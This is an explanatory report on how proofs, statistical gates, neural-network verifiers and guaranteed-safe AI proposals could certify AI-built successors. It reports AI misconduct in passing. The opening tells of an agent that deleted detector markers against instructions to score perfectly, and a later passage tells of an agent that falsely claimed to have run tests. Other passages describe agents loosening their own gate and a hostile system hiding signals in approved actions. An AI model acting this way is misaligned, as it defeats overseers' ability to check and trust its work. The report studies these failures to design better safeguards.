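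One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes in its ancestry. It had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing. Another agent made real progress on the problem and scored 1.67. A gate that chose the highest score would have picked the agent that cheated. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and reported that cheating was more frequent when the code was not hidden. They noticed the removal because the archive records every change.

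### Spending an error budget

Even an honest benchmark result may be luck. If a system tries 40 useless changes and each has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one gets through is 87 percent. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit this risk for a whole sequence of changes. The designer chooses a total error budget, such as 5 percent, and each test may use only part of it. For the test with number k, the share can be:

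budget / (k × (k + 1))

If the total probability of a wrong acceptance is limited to 5 percent, the first test may accept a change that is no improvement with a probability of at most 2.5 percent, the second 0.83 percent and the tenth 0.045 percent. These shares never add up to more than 5 percent, however many tests there are, so the probability that the system ever accepts such a change is at most 5 percent, even if earlier results influence later proposals. The system has to set aside each test's share before the results are in, and rejected proposals use up their shares too.

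A smaller share requires more evidence. Suppose that a successor solves 2 percentage points more tasks than the current system, and the designer wants a 90 percent chance of accepting it. With a formula that Wu and colleagues give for one standard test, the number of fresh tasks that both versions should attempt is:

| Test | Share of the budget | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 59,000 |
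| 2 | 0.83% | 69,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 92,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 126,000 |

Better tests may need fewer tasks. The number needed grows slowly over the sequence of tests, but it quadruples if the improvement is half as large. It also depends on how the budget is divided among the tests. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) mentions halving the share each time, which also keeps the total within the budget, but the hundredth test would then require about 500,000 tasks.

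Wu and colleagues tried their gate on a program for numerical calculations with seven possible settings, simulating 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. When the program adopted any change that did well in a quick test, 76.5 percent of runs included a harmful change. The gate let no harmful changes through and gave a slightly higher final success rate, 77.7 percent against 75.8, but it took almost nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5 percent test for each change, without a shared budget, did as well with slightly fewer evaluations. In another simulation, where even the largest improvements were modest, the gate accepted about 0.3 useful changes per run, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary test.

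Their revised paper no longer counts some earlier results, on image recognition and a simulated moon lander, as certified, because the plotted bounds did not support acceptance. In a new experiment, the gate evaluated two updates to a trained image classifier. It accepted the first, which raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and rejected the second, which showed no gain on fresh samples.

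The guarantee covers average scores, not rare disasters. A successor that does better on most tasks but causes a catastrophe once in a million trials would probably pass. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a catastrophe.

Wu and colleagues prove that such a gate will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes if the strength of the evidence in each test has a fixed upper bound. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) finds a similar limit for gates that classify changes as safe or dangerous. The benefit from changes that pass such a classifier grows far more slowly than the benefit from changes that pass a verifier. A valid proof uses no error budget, however many changes came before it.

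Several systems from 2026 build on this work. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, keeps the language model frozen and allows changes only to the software around it and to a small component that steers it. On 52 SWE-bench tasks, the added mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. These results come from single runs. Sengupta also left out the gate for changes to the surrounding software because it took too long, so the gains do not show that this gate works. Nor does Sengupta prove that the statistical guarantees hold when an agent produces the data it learns from.

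Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, conclude that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit how far such systems can improve. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) relaxes the requirement that a gate accept no bad updates. Its gate limits the expected share of accepted updates that do unacceptable damage, because limiting the chance of even one bad update can block too many good ones. This may suit a coding tool whose owners can undo a bad update, but not a handover of control.

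### Successors that must keep learning

A change may improve a system's results today and still make it worse at learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, studied when a system that changes itself can still learn reliably from limited data. Their answer depends on the VC dimension of the set of models the system could reach by changing itself. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that those models can sort into two groups in every possible way.

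For example, a system might separate two kinds of points on a line with a polynomial, and raise the degree whenever that improves the fit. A degree-9 polynomial can fit any labels on ten points, so a perfect fit to ten examples is no evidence that it will label an eleventh correctly. If the degree has a fixed upper limit, enough data will lead to a reliable result. Wang and colleagues prove that the system keeps a general guarantee of learnability if and only if the VC dimension of everything it can reach has such a limit.

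In one model of self-modifying agents, an agent changes itself only after a formal proof that the change immediately increases its utility. If the utility rewards fit and greater flexibility, the agent can lose the ability to learn even though every change has a valid proof. A proof gate with the wrong target theorem would approve each of these changes.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if the new version does better on separate validation data by a set margin and stays within a fixed limit on flexibility. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least the margin, which also limits the number of changes. If a system has an error rate of 30 percent, the best reachable rate is 10 percent and the margin is 1 percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes.

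### Changes to the gate itself

These guarantees hold only if the system cannot weaken its own gate. Wang and colleagues note that an agent may gain from loosening the rule that limits it, so the rule must be fixed, enforced from outside or protected by another gate. They do not claim to solve the regress that arises if every gate needs another to protect it. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget out of the system's reach.

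*Hyperagents* (2026), by contrast, extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also rewrite the mechanism that generates their improvements. This may speed up progress, but it leaves fewer fixed parts on which to base a guarantee.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that can modify themselves but not the separate program that scores them. The first agent makes a single attempt at each proof, and its successors can rewrite their tools and working methods. The scoring program rechecks every proof with a trusted copy of Lean, and only the result of that check counts, so an agent can't raise its score by reporting a proof that doesn't exist. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent made a similar false report when it claimed to have run tests that it hadn't.

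## What can be proved about a trained network?

Tools can prove that a small neural network meets a precise condition for every input in some region, but nobody can yet do this for a whole large language model. Much of what an AI successor does comes from its trained component, the part that runs on learned weights. If nobody can prove anything useful about that component, a proof gate has to rely on tests.

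### The code and the weights

A proof about a neural network can concern either the program that runs the network or the function that its weights compute. The program mostly multiplies and adds numbers. Its specification could be that, for any weights and any input, it returns the result of a certain formula. Agents could probably prove this, as they proved properties of cryptographic code, if someone built a formal model of the graphics processors that run the program. But the proof would hold for all possible weights, so it would apply equally to a copy of a model trained to refuse requests for help with fraud and a copy trained to grant them.

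Proving that a network refuses requires reasoning about its weights. A typical network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. An engineer who writes a loop has a reason to think it works, and a proof can build on that reason. Nobody chose a network's individual weights, so the prover has to find a reason in the numbers themselves.

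### The standard verification problem

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the usual form of the problem:

for every input x in the region X, the output f(x) satisfies the condition ψ

A network computes a function f, and a verification tool tries to prove that f(x) satisfies a condition ψ for every input x in a region X. Suppose the network correctly labels a photograph as a stop sign. X could contain every image that differs from this photograph by at most a tiny amount in each pixel, and ψ could be that the label is still "stop sign". Researchers call this property local robustness. The tool looks for a counterexample in X, and it proves the property if it can establish that there is none.

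The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, each of which either passes its input on or outputs 0. Once we know which units do which, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 units have 2^300 possible combinations, about 10^90. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Bounds by hand

A network with two ReLU units is small enough to verify on paper. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ can each be any number from −1 to 1, and it computes:

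a = x₁ + x₂
b = x₁ − x₂
y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

The aim is to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, works out a range for each quantity from the ranges before it:

1. Both a and b lie between −2 and 2.
2. So ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) lie between 0 and 2.
3. So y lies between 0 and 4.

This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. Reaching 4 would require a and b to both be 2, which is impossible because a = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and b = 2 requires x₂ = −1. The method does not account for a and b depending on the same inputs.

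A method called CROWN keeps this connection by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. If a lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it, then:

ReLU(a) ≤ u × (a − l) / (u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, the right-hand side is (a + 2)/2. The same holds for b, so y ≤ (a + 2)/2 + (b + 2)/2. Since a + b = 2x₁, the bound simplifies to x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This is better than 4 but still not good enough.

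The last step is to split the problem into cases, a technique called branch and bound:

- If a < 0, the first unit outputs 0, so y = ReLU(b), which is at most 2.
- If a ≥ 0 and b < 0, then y = a, which is at most 2.
- If a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, then y = a + b = 2x₁, which is at most 2.

The three cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 2 and the property holds. In the worst case the number of cases doubles with each unit, but with good bounds the tool can often settle a case long before it has split on all the units.

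The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these steps. The α stands for the slopes of the lines it uses as lower bounds on a ReLU. Any line through 0 with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the tool adjusts the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β stands for weights that bring each case's condition, such as a ≥ 0, into the calculation of the bound, which lets a graphics processor work on thousands of cases at once.

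Loose bounds get much looser in deeper networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the calculation across two processors and used plain intervals for some intermediate steps to reduce communication between them. This loosened the final bounds by about 2.5 in a four-layer network and by about 750 in a six-layer network. The bounds were all correct, but bounds that wide would rarely prove anything.

### The 2026 competition

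Since 2020, an annual competition called VNN-COMP has compared verification tools on the same problems. The table lists some of the networks from the 2026 round, as described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone settles into a stable state |
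| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions across ranges of flight situations |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The class stays the same for a sentence and its paraphrases, and for everything in a box around them |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 and 76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
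| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes |
| VGG-16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same under changes to between one and all 150,528 input values |

α,β-CROWN won. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Progress on ACAS Xu has been considerable. The first attempts took anything from seconds to days per problem, and some did not finish, whereas the competition now allows 116 seconds. But the success rate of 94 percent says little about networks in general, because the participants vote on which sets of problems belong in the main track.

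The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. So AI systems can already write competitive verifiers in addition to proofs.

These tools also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a counterexample they claimed to have. One tool did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug, and α,β-CROWN did so once. When a tool reports that a property holds, the user generally has to trust the whole program, because it provides no proof that a small kernel could recheck. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually, but a process for approving AI-built successors would need them from the start.

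Rounding is another weak point. Many of the methods treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so the network that runs differs slightly from the one in the proof. Ladner and colleagues note that an input very close to a boundary may count as a counterexample when the network is run one way but not another.

AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, but the largest language models with public weights have around a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. These models are transformers, and they have about 13 million times as many parameters as the larger of the two vision transformers in the table. That vision transformer has two or three layers, and its designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The proved properties are also narrow. Each robustness proof covers one image and its close neighbours, while a safety proof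 for a chatbot would have to cover every conversation.

Researchers have begun to apply verifiers to parts of language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the simplified networks used to interpret such models. Each network imitates part of a model using a small number of features with readable labels. Ladner and Althoff calculated how far these networks could differ from the layers of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. The possible gap was large and grew in later layers. Retraining one network with verification in mind lowered the guaranteed limit on the gap by about 90 percent, but they could still prove that a feature would survive the change of words for only two or three of the network's 20 strongest features.

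The verifiers do not yet scale to the complete model, so Ladner and Althoff examined each layer separately, using a range of inputs estimated from examples. To join the layers into one proof, they would need wider ranges, about five times as large at layer 6.

### Certificates for controllers

Robustness proofs concern a single output, but a controller's safety depends on what happens over many steps. Engineers handle this with a certificate, a compact object that is hard to find but easy to check and that, if valid, guarantees the desired property.

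Suppose that a controller keeps a chemical tank near a target temperature. Let x be the deviation from the target in degrees. Every minute the controller halves the deviation, and outside disturbances change it by at most 1 degree. The tank is dangerous if it is more than 5 degrees off target, and it starts within 3 degrees. A certificate called a barrier function proves that it is never dangerous. Here the function B(x) = 3 − |x| works, because it meets three conditions:

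- B(x) ≥ 0 in every starting state.
- B(x) < 0 in every dangerous state.
- If B(x) ≥ 0 now, then B(x) ≥ 0 a minute later.

The last condition holds because a deviation of at most 3 degrees becomes at most 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 degrees in one step. The tank therefore stays within 3 degrees of the target however long the controller runs, although the proof covers only one step. A Lyapunov function is a similar certificate for stability. It is 0 at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step, so the system must approach the target. Without disturbances, |x| would be a Lyapunov function for the tank.

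Guessing a certificate for a flying drone is much harder, so researchers train one neural network as the controller and another as the certificate. If the verifier finds a state where a condition fails, they can train further on that state. As with Necula's proof-carrying code, the certificate may come from any source. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose certificates, and Lean or an automatic logic solver checks them.

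The conditions have the same form as the standard verification problem, since each must hold for every state in a region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on checking them with α,β-CROWN. For barrier functions built from ReLU networks, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a condition that holds exactly when the certificate is valid, so its algorithm can both confirm valid certificates and refute invalid ones.

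The certificates in the 2026 competition were for systems with two to six state variables, such as position and speed. In one set of problems, the proof had to cover the entire bounded state space, not just the regions around a few examples. The drone problems replace the drone's physics with a small network trained to imitate them, so a proof applies to that network. An AI agent that works on the open internet has no such short list of state variables, and nobody has an equation for how its surroundings will change.

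### Compact proofs of average performance

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a minimum accuracy for small neural networks across all possible inputs. They trained 151 single-layer transformers to find the largest number in a list of four, each between 0 and 63. Accuracy was the share of the 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists for which a network gives the right answer.

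The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list. It gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 percent on average, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. This method would be impractical for a network with longer inputs, because each extra number multiplies the work by more than 64.

To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out how the networks solve the task. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest usually dominates. The order of the list hardly matters. The researchers also proved that a network of this design gets a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right, which leaves far fewer cases to check. For example, checking lists that contain only 50, 31 and 12 and lists that contain only 50, 31 and 7 is enough to cover the list 12, 50, 7, 31.

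| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the network and group similar cases | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The most heavily simplified version | about 2 million | 28.3% |

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and consistently found that shorter proofs needed a better understanding of the network and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees were stronger when the explanation they relied on matched the network more closely.

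Each proof has a general part, which holds for any weights, and a calculation that uses the weights of a particular network. Someone who retrains the network only has to repeat the calculation, and the same would be true for a successor of the same design. If the successor solved the task in a different way, the calculation would still give a correct guarantee, but probably a weak one.

The guarantee weakens because the explanation never covers the whole network. The leftover parts look like noise, but a proof has to allow for the most damage they could do. Suppose that 10,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01, add up in some later unit. If they are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, and the total will typically be around 1. But unless the proof shows that they cancel, it has to allow for a total of 100.

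Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they approximated each of the four matrices that determine the attention. The worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. In another part of the network, a cruder way of bounding the leftover reduced a guarantee of 63 percent to 0.0003 percent. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, there would often be no compact proof for even a very good prover to find.

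Later work has improved the method without solving this problem. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a simple and accurate explanation should lead to a short proof with a strong guarantee. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that, in networks trained on a type of algebra problem, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. It also addresses what it calls the key bottleneck, the need to write a new proof by hand for each network and task.

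Its solution is to build the proof from a crosscoder, a network that describes the activity in many layers of a model in terms of a shared set of features. The proof moves through the model layer by layer:

error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error from this layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an error. If each of ten layers could triple an error, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 590. The researchers obtained meaningful bounds for single layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but their bound for the whole model was too loose to be useful. They also trained crosscoders so that one feature accounts for most of the activity at each unit, which makes the proof's approximations more accurate.

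### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, proposes giving up the worst-case assumption. Its 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* sets out to formalize heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. A heuristic argument about the 10,000 errors would estimate their total at around 1. If someone later pointed out that half the errors always have the same sign, the estimate would change. A valid proof never needs revising in this way, because its conclusion follows from its axioms regardless of what is learned later.

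The researchers hope to use such arguments to estimate the risk of catastrophes too rare to turn up in tests. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes a model M and a second network C that outputs 1 when M does something catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The chance of a catastrophe is the average output of C. An argument based on the structure of M and C might give a useful estimate of this average even when C outputs 0 in every random test.

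The network with two ReLU units shows how to estimate an average without sampling. Suppose x₁ and x₂ now come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then a and b are also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 2. The ReLU of such a number averages about 0.56, so y averages about 1.13.

In deeper networks, the sums only roughly follow a bell curve. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes algorithms, developed for the Alignment Research Center, that also track the departures from that curve layer by layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and random weights, the algorithms were more accurate than random sampling that used the same amount of computing. This held over a very wide range of computing budgets, and in some cases they were more accurate by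 a factor of more than 100. Their advantage was larger for rarer events.

Trained networks are a harder case than random ones because training creates relationships between their weights. The theorems about the algorithms concern the average error over random weights, so they do not guarantee the estimate for any particular network. A builder with a stake in the result might also arrange the weights so that a disaster depends on relationships the estimator ignores, which would make the estimate unreliable.

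Sampling can give firm but narrow statistical guarantees about language models. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) considers the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. If 1,000 random answers are all harmless, a standard formula gives 99 percent confidence that this probability is below about 0.53 percent. The paper's own method searches for harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. This total cannot exceed the true probability, so the method can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

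### What better provers could change

Some important claims about trained networks have no formal statement. People want a successor to be honest and to have good intentions, but Levine lists precise definitions of an AI system's goals and beliefs among the things mathematicians still have to supply. "Harmful" has no formal definition either. Nazeri and colleagues leave the decision about whether text is harmful to what they call an oracle, which may be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. If a proof showed that a model never produces text the classifier flags, the model could still produce harmful text, because the classifier is a trained network that can make mistakes. Better provers cannot help until someone has written down what they should prove. AI systems may suggest definitions, but people would have to decide whether a definition captures what they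 mean by honesty.

Other claims depend on the world outside the network. Whether a drone will avoid people depends on wind, batteries and the people themselves, and whether medical advice does harm depends on the patient. A better prover can work out the consequences of a model of the world, even one too complicated for people to analyse, but it cannot establish that the model is accurate, just as it could not supply the Gödel machine's missing axioms.

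Better provers could help most with claims that are precise and concern only the network, but whose proofs are too long. One such claim is that no prompt of up to 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) makes the model reveal a certain password. If the model always stops after a fixed number of steps, this claim is decidable, since a computer could in principle try every prompt. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^5000 prompts. A useful proof would have to exploit the network's structure, as Gross and colleagues did when they reduced 140 trillion operations to 34 million. They had to work out that structure themselves, but AI agents could do much of this work for larger networks.

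There may be no short proof for some networks, and some claims about networks are false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21 percent of cases, so no prover can show that the model ignores such changes.

The builder can then change the network instead. Researchers already train image classifiers to be easy to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one that labels 83.5 percent of test images correctly. For 66 percent of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network gives the correct label and keeps giving it when each colour value changes by up to 2/255. A similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 labelled only 57.2 percent correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove this robustness for 35.5 percent. An AI company might not accept such a loss of accuracy in a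 successor meant to be more capable than the current system.

A simpler way to protect a password is to have ordinary code delete it from every reply. A proof that the code does this holds whatever the model's weights are. But the proof covers only the exact string, so the model could still reveal the password by spelling it backwards.

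## How do guaranteed-safe AI proposals use proofs, and would that cover successors?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals in which an AI system may act only if a mathematical guarantee, ideally a checked proof, shows that the effects will stay within agreed limits. The proof is about a formal model of the system's surroundings, so it need not involve the weights of the network that suggested the action. The idea is attractive because proofs about large networks are still out of reach. But someone has to write the model, and the lack of such a model was one reason the Gödel machine remained theoretical. For an AI-built successor, the approach could cover much of the software around the network, but not yet what the successor does among people.

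### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components. The world model is a mathematical account of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification in every situation the model allows.

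Take a water tank that fills from a stream and empties through a pump, with an AI system in charge of the pump. The water level is the percentage of the tank that is full, and the world model is one line:

water level in an hour = water level now + inflow − outflow

The hourly inflow can be anything from 2 to 4, and the pump can remove up to 4. The specification is that the water level must stay between 10 and 90. Suppose the AI system proposes to pump out 4 whenever the tank is more than half full, and 2 otherwise. The proof that this rule is safe has two cases:

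- If the water level is above 50 and at most 90, it changes by between −2 and 0. It ends above 48 and no higher than 90.
- If the water level is between 10 and 50, it changes by between 0 and +2. It ends no lower than 10 and no higher than 52.

A tank that starts within the limits stays within them as long as the model is right. The model gives a range for the inflow rather than a prediction, and the proof covers every sequence of inflows within that range. Where engineers have good data, they can use probabilities instead, and the guarantee might be that the chance of an overflow in any year is below one in a million.

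Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Low grades | Middle grades | High grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | No model, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Learned models of cause and effect, which experts test (2) or audit in full (3) | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics (4), or a specification that holds in every possible world (5) |
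| Specification (0 to 7) | None, human judges' intuitions, or ordinary language that an AI system interprets | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3), formal rules with some learned concepts (4), or AI-written rules that people audit (5) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety (6), or everything people want in all contexts (7) |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | None, or various kinds of tests (1 to 3) | Automated searches for failures, some of which would cover every input if they ran forever (4 to 7) | A known degree of coverage after a finite time (8), a valid limit on the chance of failure (9), or a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

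In guaranteed-safe AI proposals, a guarantee counts as strong only if the verifier reaches grade 8 or higher. A formal proof reaches grade 9 even if it is far too long to read, because people only need to understand the checker. Grades can vary within one system, which might use exact models of its sensors and loose models of the people nearby.

### How a gatekeeper handles a system that nobody trusts

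A gatekeeper is a proof gate that also contains a world model. The idea comes from Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research. Together with the deployment rules that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, the workflow runs as follows:

1. Experts write the world model and the specification with help from AI systems, and people audit both.
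2. A powerful AI system, kept away from the outside world, trains a smaller controller for the task. It also searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model.
3. A proof checker, itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the proof.
4. If the checker accepts it, the operators run the controller for a limited period. A monitor compares measurements with the model, and a simple backup controller takes over if they disagree.
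5. Before the period ends, the controller needs a fresh proof. Without one, the operators move the plant to a safe state.

The controller needs a proof but the powerful system does not, just as the host in proof-carrying code does not have to trust a program's author. If the controller is a neural network, the proof concerns its weights, so the powerful system trains a small network that is easy to verify.

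The gatekeeper can also check single actions, with no proof about the controller. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, mentions this approach, called the black-box simplex architecture. An action passes if the backup controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. In the water tank, the rule with the two-case proof can serve as the backup, and it works from any water level between 10 and 90. Suppose an AI system proposes leaving the pump off for an hour to save electricity. At a water level of 80, the gatekeeper allows this because the tank can reach at most 84. At 88, it refuses because the tank might reach 92, which is outside the backup's range, and the backup runs the pump instead. The check takes two additions, however complicated the AI system is.

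Dalrymple and colleagues also give a general reason to expect models of the world to be easier to check than neural networks. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is very hard to understand. They say that whether this holds in each field is still an open question.

A hostile system could hide a message in an answer that passes the gatekeeper's check. If several pump settings are safe, its choice among them could send a signal to someone watching the electricity meter, and a specification about water would not rule that out. The gatekeeper could limit this by accepting only one answer to each problem, such as the cheapest safe plan, with a fixed rule for ties.

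Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) relies less on gatekeepers than on replacing untrusted parts. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the approach, AI systems would write ordinary software to do the work of neural networks, or extract it from trained networks, and then prove it correct. The proofs would extend down to the hardware, since attackers have broken into verified software by exploiting the physics of memory chips. Sensors, memory and processors would each come with a proof based on physics, and the proofs for larger systems would build on these. Some of the suggested products are modest, such as AI chips that provably work only in a certain place or stop after a certain time.

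### The gap between the model and the world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the most detailed criticism, rests on the point that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software, so perfect software would still have left about 80 percent.

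Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything that can happen and probably much more. This answers Dickson's complaint that nobody can measure the starting state of the world in enough detail, since a range will do. She also argues that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them visible.

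A looser model makes it harder for any plan to pass, however. If the inflow to the tank could be anything up to 10, no rule could pass, because the pump removes at most 4. The modeller has to make the range wide enough to be true and narrow enough to leave some plan acceptable. Ammann's example of a good simplified model is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs in a simulation, and the robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people. But Ammann notes that the simplification has no proven limit on its error. A robot can win many matches with a model that is occasionally wrong, but a safety guarantee also has to hold against an opponent looking for those errors.

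Dickson also accuses the proponents of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the ARIA programme, answered that the specification can itself allow a small probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubt about the model could enter the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan that is proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

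(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the model of the tank has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong in any given hour. The guarantee then has a 97.6 percent chance of holding for a day, but only about a 0.016 percent chance of holding for a year, which is too low to be useful. A new proof every day would not by itself improve these figures. The monitor helps if it detects the error early enough for the backup to take over.

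### People and living cells

Dickson's examples become harder when the model has to include biology. He argues that a prover would need to simulate the whole body over several years to know exactly what a new virus does to a person. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which researchers had chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds adds that the purpose of roughly 40 percent of human RNA is still unknown. He compares the request to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

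One reader of Dickson's essay objected that the proponents had asked a narrower question. A machine that makes DNA could provably refuse to produce certain known pathogens by checking sequences against a list, without simulating a body. That reply is fair for known pathogens, but Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a system that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use is low. Dickson's objection applies fully to that proposal.

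People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, since such a model would itself be a human-level AI system. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to cover them all. In a comment on Ammann's post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asked how anyone could do this for human psychology, and how a specification could forbid an AI system to exploit it. For a chatbot, if the set includes people who will do whatever it suggests, hardly any open conversation could be proved safe, but leaving those people out makes the model false.

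Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This does not quite follow, because the system's predictions may come from learned weights that no one can audit, and a gatekeeper needs a model that people have checked.

### Specifications and cost

Even with a perfect model, someone has to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary cases may fail once a powerful system optimises for it. For example, a care robot that never lets its patient out of bed would satisfy a specification that counts only falls. They require every specification to be one that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further, but this does not help if the measure is wrong.

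Guaranteed-safe AI proposals include several ways to specify safety. Designers can describe safety for a whole system where they can't describe it for a part. Nobody can define formally which camera images show a pedestrian, but engineers can require a car to keep its distance from every solid object. Designers can also write conservative specifications that forbid more than necessary. AI systems can help by proposing specifications and finding cases in which two candidates disagree. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, still considers it "genuinely hard" to get the specifications and assumptions right for real systems and at scale.

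Hatfield-Dodds approves of using AI to write verified software but thinks it is no substitute for work on the safety of general AI systems. He says a company that limited itself to verified tools would be uncompetitive. In his founding document, Dalrymple tried to work out how competitive the restricted approach had to be. In a simple game-theoretic model, rival countries or companies could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees, provided the agreement lasted less than 15 years and offered more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a model and a specification can serve many AI systems, so a new system would take fewer resources to verify than the first. This would favour successors, each of which would need only its own proof. None of these arguments establishes how much valuable work can take place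 inside a model. The reader who asked Ammann about psychology also asked for that figure.

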